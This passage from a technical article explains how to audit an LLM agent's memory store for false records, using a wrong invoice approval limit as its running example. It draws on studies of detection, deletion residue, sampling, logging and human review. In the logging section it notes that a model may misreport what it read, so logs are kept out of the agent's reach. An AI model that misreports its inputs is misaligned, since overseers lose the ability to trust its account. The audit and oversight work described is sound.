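The 67% figure overstates how reliable the diagnosis is. The system had up to five attempts, and the researchers counted a success if any attempt named the right step. After the first attempt, they also told the system that its answer was wrong. Without that hint, it noticed nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases with a false value, because the false record supported the false answer. Most of the planted false values lasted to the end of the dialogue.

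In normal use, nobody tells the agent which answers are wrong, so it has to check them all. In a test without this information, the system corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but changed 44 of 1,244 correct ones to wrong ones. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%, a small gain for the extra work.

Checking the steps separately was important. In an earlier version, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and asked it to identify the faulty step from the whole history at once. On its first attempt, the model picked the answering step 74% of the time. The resulting repairs worked no better than asking it to answer again more carefully.

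Self-diagnosis doesn't solve the problem of the seven copies, because if every record and every earlier version gives the limit as 500, the agent will find only records that support its mistake. The researchers suggest that finding such errors probably requires information from outside the memory, such as Dana's account of the limit.

### Accurate records that teach a false rule

Sometimes a repeated failure has no false record behind it. Suppose the store contains six accurate notes about invoices that Dana approved, all for more than 500. The agent might infer a limit of 500 that none of the notes states. Every note would pass a source check, and removing any one of them might not change the agent's inference.

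Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) study errors like this in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*. In one experiment, an agent's memory holds six correctly labelled film reviews, but every positive review carries the tag "[!]". The agent may learn that the tag means "positive". The researchers test this by showing it a negative review with the same tag.

Their method, FAME, examines the model's hidden states just before it answers. It measures how much these change when the question changes:

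Δ = (1/*N*) × Σ [*h*(*M*₋ᵢ, *q*′) − *h*(*M*₋ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of examples in memory, *h* is the hidden state, *q*′ is the altered question, *M*₋ᵢ is the memory without example *i*, and *q*ᵢ is that example's question. The method then checks whether the change goes in the expected direction. For example, a tagged negative review should move the model towards "negative", so FAME reports a false belief if the hidden state doesn't move far enough that way.

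In four controlled tests, the method's AUC was 0.76 to 0.97, compared with 0.50 to 0.68 for a detector based on the model's confidence in its answer. On benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning, its AUC was 0.72 to 0.86, which was 0.02 to 0.15 higher than the next best method's. In one of the mathematics tests, adding more misleading examples made the false rule stronger.

FAME needs access to hidden states, and the memories in these tests were worked examples rather than facts about a user. Someone also has to write the altered questions and decide whether the answer should change. An auditor who can do that could often ask the agent the questions and read its answers instead. For the invoices, the auditor could present several amounts between 500 and 5,000 and see which the agent holds back. If the agent has inferred a false limit, adding a record of the actual rule is probably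 a better repair than deleting accurate notes.

### Deleting the copies and testing the repair

Deleting a false record may leave its claim in summaries and other records made from it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* by hiding random codes in users' past conversations, having a memory system process the conversations, and then deleting the codes in different ways. Afterwards, they asked the agent for the codes directly, indirectly and with a trick request.

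Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that the agent still reveals after deletion. They calculate it separately for codes that survive in the original text and in the summaries, and report the higher of the two:

FRS = max(FRS for original text, FRS for summaries)

These are the scores when the system summarised the conversations as lists of key facts:

| What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
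|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the original text | 21% | 22% |
| The code in the original text and the summaries | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original text made no measurable difference to the score. The score was about 20% because most summaries had already left the code out, and any code that had reached a summary was as easy to recover as before. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the code from them, and replacing it with a redaction marker each reduced the score to zero.

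The deletion test used only 50 conversation histories, so a result of zero doesn't rule out a true rate of a few per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that it also counted only exact copies of the codes. A false invoice limit can survive in many wordings, so an auditor would have to judge whether the agent's answers still imply it.

To repair the invoice records, an auditor could:

1. Ask Dana for the correct limit.
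2. Find every record that states or implies a limit of 500, using provenance as well as searches by wording and meaning. Include rules that a model derived from the agent's actions, and the memories of other agents.
3. Replace these with one correct record that names its source and date. Keep the old ones where the agent can't read them, in case the auditor has made a mistake.
4. Exclude the agent's old messages about the limit from future summaries.
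5. Rerun the task with an invoice for 700, which the agent should pay, and one for 6,000, which it should still hold back.
6. Ask the agent directly what the limit is.

The second invoice in step 5 matters because an agent that has lost the approval rule altogether would also pay the invoice for 700. The direct question can expose a copy of the record that the agent doesn't retrieve when it handles the two invoices.

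The auditor should also let the system write and merge new records before checking again, because *KEEPER* showed that a corrected claim can become false later. If the error used to appear in 20% of sessions, the auditor would need to see 14 sessions in a row without it before the probability of such a run, if the error rate had not changed, fell below 5%. Finally, the auditor should rerun the original write with the old records hidden. If the model writes 500 again, the developer will have to change the write step.

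## Dividing an audit's effort between the two kinds of error

An auditor can rarely run every test on every record. Checking a random sample takes less work, but the resulting error rate doesn't show whether one false claim keeps recurring or the sample contains many unrelated mistakes.

Suppose a store holds 2,000 records, 40 of them false, and the auditor draws 100 at random and checks each against a reliable source.

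| False records in the store | Error rate | False records expected in the sample | Chance of finding any particular false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 copies of one claim | 2% | 2 | 87% |
| 40 different errors | 2% | 2 | 5% |
| One claim, after the store has merged its 40 copies | 0.05% | 0.05 | 5% |

The 87% comes from the chance that the sample misses all 40 copies:

(1900/2000) × (1899/1999) × … × (1861/1961) ≈ 0.13

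The auditor would report roughly the same error rate in the first two cases. If the false records are copies, the auditor can use any one of them to search for the other 39. If they are different errors, correcting the two in the sample leaves 38 in the store.

Merging lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.05%, although nobody has corrected anything and the agent can still retrieve the false claim. Even without merging, an audit can easily miss a claim with few copies. The sample would have only a 30% chance of including any of the seven records of the invoice limit.

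A larger sample helps with common errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of an error that affects a fraction *f* of the records, the auditor needs a sample of

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

*n* is 149 for an error in 2% of records, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The formula assumes a very large store. In a store of 2,000 records, the auditor would need to check only 277 for an error that affects 1% of them. But to have a 95% chance of finding the one merged record, the auditor would have to check 1,863 of the remaining 1,961.

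These numbers also assume that the check never misses an error. In the tests on real records in *Memory Is a Derivation*, the best combination of model and method rejected only 41% of unsupported records. If a checker like that missed errors independently, the sample needed to catch an error found in 1% of records would grow from 299 to 730. If the errors were all copies of one claim, the checker might well miss every copy.

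### Counting before the store merges its records

The auditor should use the write log, which lists records as the model first wrote them, to count how often a claim recurs. If the store has reduced 40 writes of the same claim to one record, the log still contains all 40.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that tries to preserve this count when it merges lessons. After each task, the agent writes one to three short lessons. A model then merges lessons that mean the same thing into guidelines, and each guideline includes the number of lessons it came from. In one test, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, and the other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons.

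An early version of the system rebuilt each guideline from a fixed list of fields that didn't include its lesson count, so the team lost the counts without getting an error message. Another version nearly corrupted the counts because it counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice in the same merge. The system now checks that the counts still add up to the original number of lessons.

A high count is a reason to check a record first, but it doesn't show that the record is correct. Under one guideline with a high count, the agent was to keep fetching pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed the remaining results. The researchers had to reword the guideline by hand.

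A low count is also not a reason to delete a record. Jayaram and colleagues had a model condense the lessons into 12 general rules, which raised the share of tasks the agent completed by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points for all 191 guidelines. They attribute the difference mainly to the guidelines that came from a single lesson.

Other designs also keep the count. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that marks later duplicates as redundant and hides them from searches, but leaves them in the store. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, a request to combine duplicates must name the record that stays and the ones it replaces. Anthropic's *Dreams* page describes a feature that reorganises an agent's memory, writing the results to a new store and leaving the old one unchanged. An auditor can then count the copies in the old store before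 anyone adopts the new one.

### Weighting records by how the agent uses them

A single merged record may be one of the most frequently used. Suppose 120 of the 4,000 retrievals in the agent's log for a month returned the false invoice limit. If the auditor draws 100 retrievals instead of 100 records, the chance of finding the false limit rises from 5% to 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The auditor will also have fewer than 100 records to check, because frequently used ones come up more than once.

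Perhaps few systems keep the necessary data, but it takes up little space. Ha and colleagues' system stores a usage count, a date of last use and the supporting passage with each record.

An auditor who chose records only by retrieval count would miss a wrong bank account number that the agent reads once a year, just before a large payment. The auditor should also consider which actions depend on a record and which other records a model derived from it. With 100 checks, the auditor could reasonably draw 50 records from the retrieval log, choose 25 that control expensive actions, and take 25 at random from the whole store. The 50 draws would still have a 78% chance of finding the invoice limit. Only the 25 random records give a direct estimate of the store's error rate, and 25 is too few for a precise one.

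### Reserving a check for the critical record

An agent can also check its own records before it acts, but it may choose the wrong ones. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories and let them look up the sources of only two. According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and must not be used again. In one condition, a later record had withdrawn this ban, but the memory still included it. An agent that looked up the memory's source would see both the original record and the withdrawal.

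The agent first chose which two memories to check. It then learned that a competitor had cut its price again, which made the discount tempting, and decided what to do. In some runs it received the two sources it had asked for. In others, the experimenter used one of the two checks on the outdated ban, so the agent still saw only two sources.

Nakayashiki ran this on six recent Claude and GPT models, 25 times each. In a replication with new wording, the decision followed the current record in 147 of 150 runs when one check was reserved for the ban, but in only 38 of 150 when the agents chose both checks themselves. The rate fell because agents choosing their own checks looked at the ban in only 37 runs. They followed the current record in all 37 of those runs and in one of the other 113.

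The agents seem to have left the ban unchecked because it looked settled. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad outcome and the ban with neutral text, the share of agents that checked this memory rose from 23% to 73%.

Another test, about choosing a supplier, contained a mistake. In the scenario, the current contract would expire in three days, but the new supplier needed six weeks to start, so agents could have a good reason not to switch even after reading the current record. Of the 20 that read it and didn't switch, 17 mentioned the deadline. Nakayashiki corrected that one sentence and repeated the test. The result with a reserved check rose from 130 to 146 of 150, while the result without one barely changed, from 38 to 36. The paper reports both versions.

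An auditor can't copy the reserved check directly, because the experimenter knew which memory was outdated. A more practical version is a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions under consideration. In a store with three such memories, one outdated, the instruction raised the number of correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. But the outdated limit was the one on the tempting action, so the instruction suited the test unusually well. Telling agents the date of the newest source for each memory didn't help.

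The problem was also specific to small budgets. Agents checked the outdated ban in 17% of runs when they had two checks and in 89% when they had four. Real stores hold far more than six records, so agents and auditors will usually be closer to the two-check case. These constructed scenarios don't show how often limits go out of date in practice, but they suggest that an auditor should set aside some checks for records that permit or forbid a costly action, such as the invoice limit, however settled those records look.

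### What each method finds

| Method | Stable errors | Varying errors | Needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Depends on the number of copies: 87% for 40, 5% for one | The same | A reliable source | A person's time for each record |
| Count of claims in the write log | Finds those the model has written in several sessions, but can't tell them from true claims | Finds only those that later records copied | A log from before merging | One pass to group the log by meaning |
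| Agreement check | Misses most; AUC 0.34–0.55 | Finds most; AUC 0.80–0.96 | The transcript and the original model | Several extra writes per transcript |
| Rewrite by a different model | Finds those the two models don't share | Finds many | The transcript | One extra write per transcript |
| Source check by a model | Can find them, but caught only 10–41% of all unsupported records in one test | Can find them; the test didn't separate the kinds | The history, or an outside authority for the truth | A search and at least one model call per record |
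| Removal test | Finds the record behind a repeated failure, unless other copies remain | The same, if the agent keeps rereading the record | A failure that recurs and a safe test environment | (*n* + 1) × *r* runs for *n* records |

The AUCs come from Darshan and colleagues' trivia questions, so they may not hold for memory writes. The source-check range comes from *Memory Is a Derivation*.

The two kinds of error differ as much in the effort needed to repair them as in the effort needed to detect them. One question to Dana settles every copy of the invoice limit, while 40 unrelated errors need up to 40 separate enquiries. A person's time is therefore best spent on claims that recur or control important actions. Auditors can repeat the writes to screen the rest for varying errors, which takes computation but no human knowledge of the facts.

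### The logs an audit requires

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list what an agent's software should record each time information moves into or out of memory. For an audit of false records, the essential logs are:

- **Writes:** the text of each new record, when and in which session the model wrote it, the passages it came from, and the model and instructions. Without the last two, nobody can repeat the write.
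- **Merges and rewrites:** which records went in, which came out, and which ones the new version replaced.
- **Retrievals:** which records entered the model's input, and for which task.
- **Actions:** what the agent did, and which records were in its input at the time.
- **Deletions and restorations:** who made the change and which version of the store it affected.

A model may misreport what it read, so the software around it should write these logs and keep them where the agent can't edit them. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, an entry averaged 524 bytes and took well under a millisecond to write. A thousand entries would fill about half a megabyte, not counting the transcripts they point to.

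They also compared these logs with ordinary ones on 240 agent runs, half of which contained planted faults. The full logs led to the right step in 98% of the faulty runs, compared with 17% for a log of tool calls alone. Removing the links between each piece of text and its source from the full logs lowered their success rate to 48%. The researchers planted the kinds of fault that their logs were designed to expose, so real failures would probably be harder to trace.

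Existing systems fall short of this list. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that every memory system it reviewed supported writing and retrieval, but none fully supported handling conflicts or checking records against evidence. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), points out that if a system never recorded where its memories came from, an auditor can inspect only their current contents.

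Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, compared the published designs of Mem0 and MemOS. The Mem0 paper describes how the system adds, updates and deletes records, but doesn't specify how to authorise a write or restore an earlier state. The MemOS paper describes source information, versions and snapshots. Some of the survey's authors also worked on MemOS, and they say its source links still need testing after records have been summarised or merged. They suggest measuring the share of records an auditor can trace to an original event.

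A log can also expire before the audit. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that every change to a record in its managed agents' memory creates a version that later changes don't overwrite. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a field that identifies who made the change. But according to i-SCOOP's *claude managed agents memory*, a secondary source, the service keeps older versions for only 30 days, though recent ones stay longer. An auditor who investigates an invoice problem after three months may find that the version containing the first false write is gone. To prevent this, the developer would need to export the versions regularly and keep each transcript for as long as any record depends on it.

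It's also worth testing that the log works at all. Jayaram and colleagues found that part of one IBM product never called the function that saved memories. The store stopped growing, nobody saw an error, and the team's first evaluation found no significant effect of memory.

### What a person can inspect

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows software developers what a coding agent remembers and how it uses those memories. Before each turn, the developer approves or rejects new records, sees possible conflicts and outdated entries, and can change which records the agent will read. While the agent works, it cites the records it is using. Afterwards, a separate model run classifies each record by whether it shaped the work, was violated, didn't apply or had no visible effect. The developer can also open the history of any record.

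The team compared this with two common arrangements in a study of 132 people, who each built parts of two web applications. One group had automatic memory with a summary they could read, and another shared an editable text file with the agent. *MemoSync* users scored 60% on the programming tasks, compared with 48% for automatic memory and 51% for the text file. They also scored highest on knowing what the agent had stored, with 94% compared with 87% and 76%.

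The group with the text file could read everything in it but knew the least about what the agent had stored. Being able to read a memory store isn't enough if nobody can keep up with its contents. One developer in a later week-long trial had a memory file of more than 2,000 lines before switching to *MemoSync*.

Zhang and colleagues measured whether the stored text matched what users wanted, and *MemoSync*'s audit checks whether the agent followed a record. The study therefore doesn't show that the system finds false records. If the agent held back an invoice for 700 because of the false limit, the audit would correctly report that the record had affected its work. An auditor can still use that result to decide which records to check first, because it shows which ones affect behaviour.

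Reviewing every proposed record takes effort. *MemoSync* users made about 70 checks and 25 changes over four sessions, while the other groups made fewer than 10 checks and hardly any changes. The *MemoSync* users didn't report a heavier workload, but some developers in the trial wanted fewer confirmations for simple instructions. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a long software project in which a model proposed 340 records of past decisions and failed approaches. The agent usually reviewed them first, and a person then checked its review in batches. Only 106 were kept. The rejected records were not necessarily false, but without review the store would have accumulated all 340.

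### An audit in order

1. Copy the store, its logs and the surviving transcripts before the next merge. Run a test session to confirm that new records reach the log.
2. Group the write log by claim. For each claim, count the writes and the separate origins.
3. Add how often the agent retrieved each claim and which actions depend on it.
4. Check the claims at the top of this list against an authority, such as Dana or the written policy.
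5. Check a random sample of the remaining records to estimate how many isolated errors there are.
6. Rerun a sample of writes with the old records hidden, to find varying errors that the first checks missed.
7. If the agent has a repeated failure, run removal tests on the records it retrieved for that task, grouping those that make the same claim.
8. Correct the false claims and everything derived from them, then test whether they are really gone.

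Before step 8, the auditor should measure how much the agent's results vary between identical runs. Jayaram and colleagues ran the same setup twice and found that about 32 of 168 tasks switched between success and failure, while the total number of successes barely changed. One task that succeeds after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deletion helped.

### Testing whether a deleted claim is gone

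To check that no copy of a deleted claim survives, Lin and colleagues recommend testing the agent with direct questions, paraphrases, related questions and multi-turn conversations. The auditor should ask the same questions before the deletion, because if the agent didn't reveal the claim then, its silence afterwards is little evidence that the claim is gone. It also helps to compare the agent with one that never had the record, since a model might give 500 as a typical approval limit without having stored it.

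The sampling formula applies here too. If none of 299 independent test questions brings out the claim, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such questions would. This result applies only to the kinds of question tested. Because an agent can write a deleted claim back into memory, the auditor should also test in a new session, and should check that restoring an old snapshot doesn't bring the claim back.

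Deleting everything derived from a bad source can remove a lot of good material. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted 1% of the turns in a set of long conversations, along with every memory written from text that included them. When the model had written its memories from whole sessions, 73% of the memories were lost, and the score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had written them from four turns at a time, 3.8% were lost and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A developer who expects to correct memories later should therefore have the model write each one from a short stretch of conversation.
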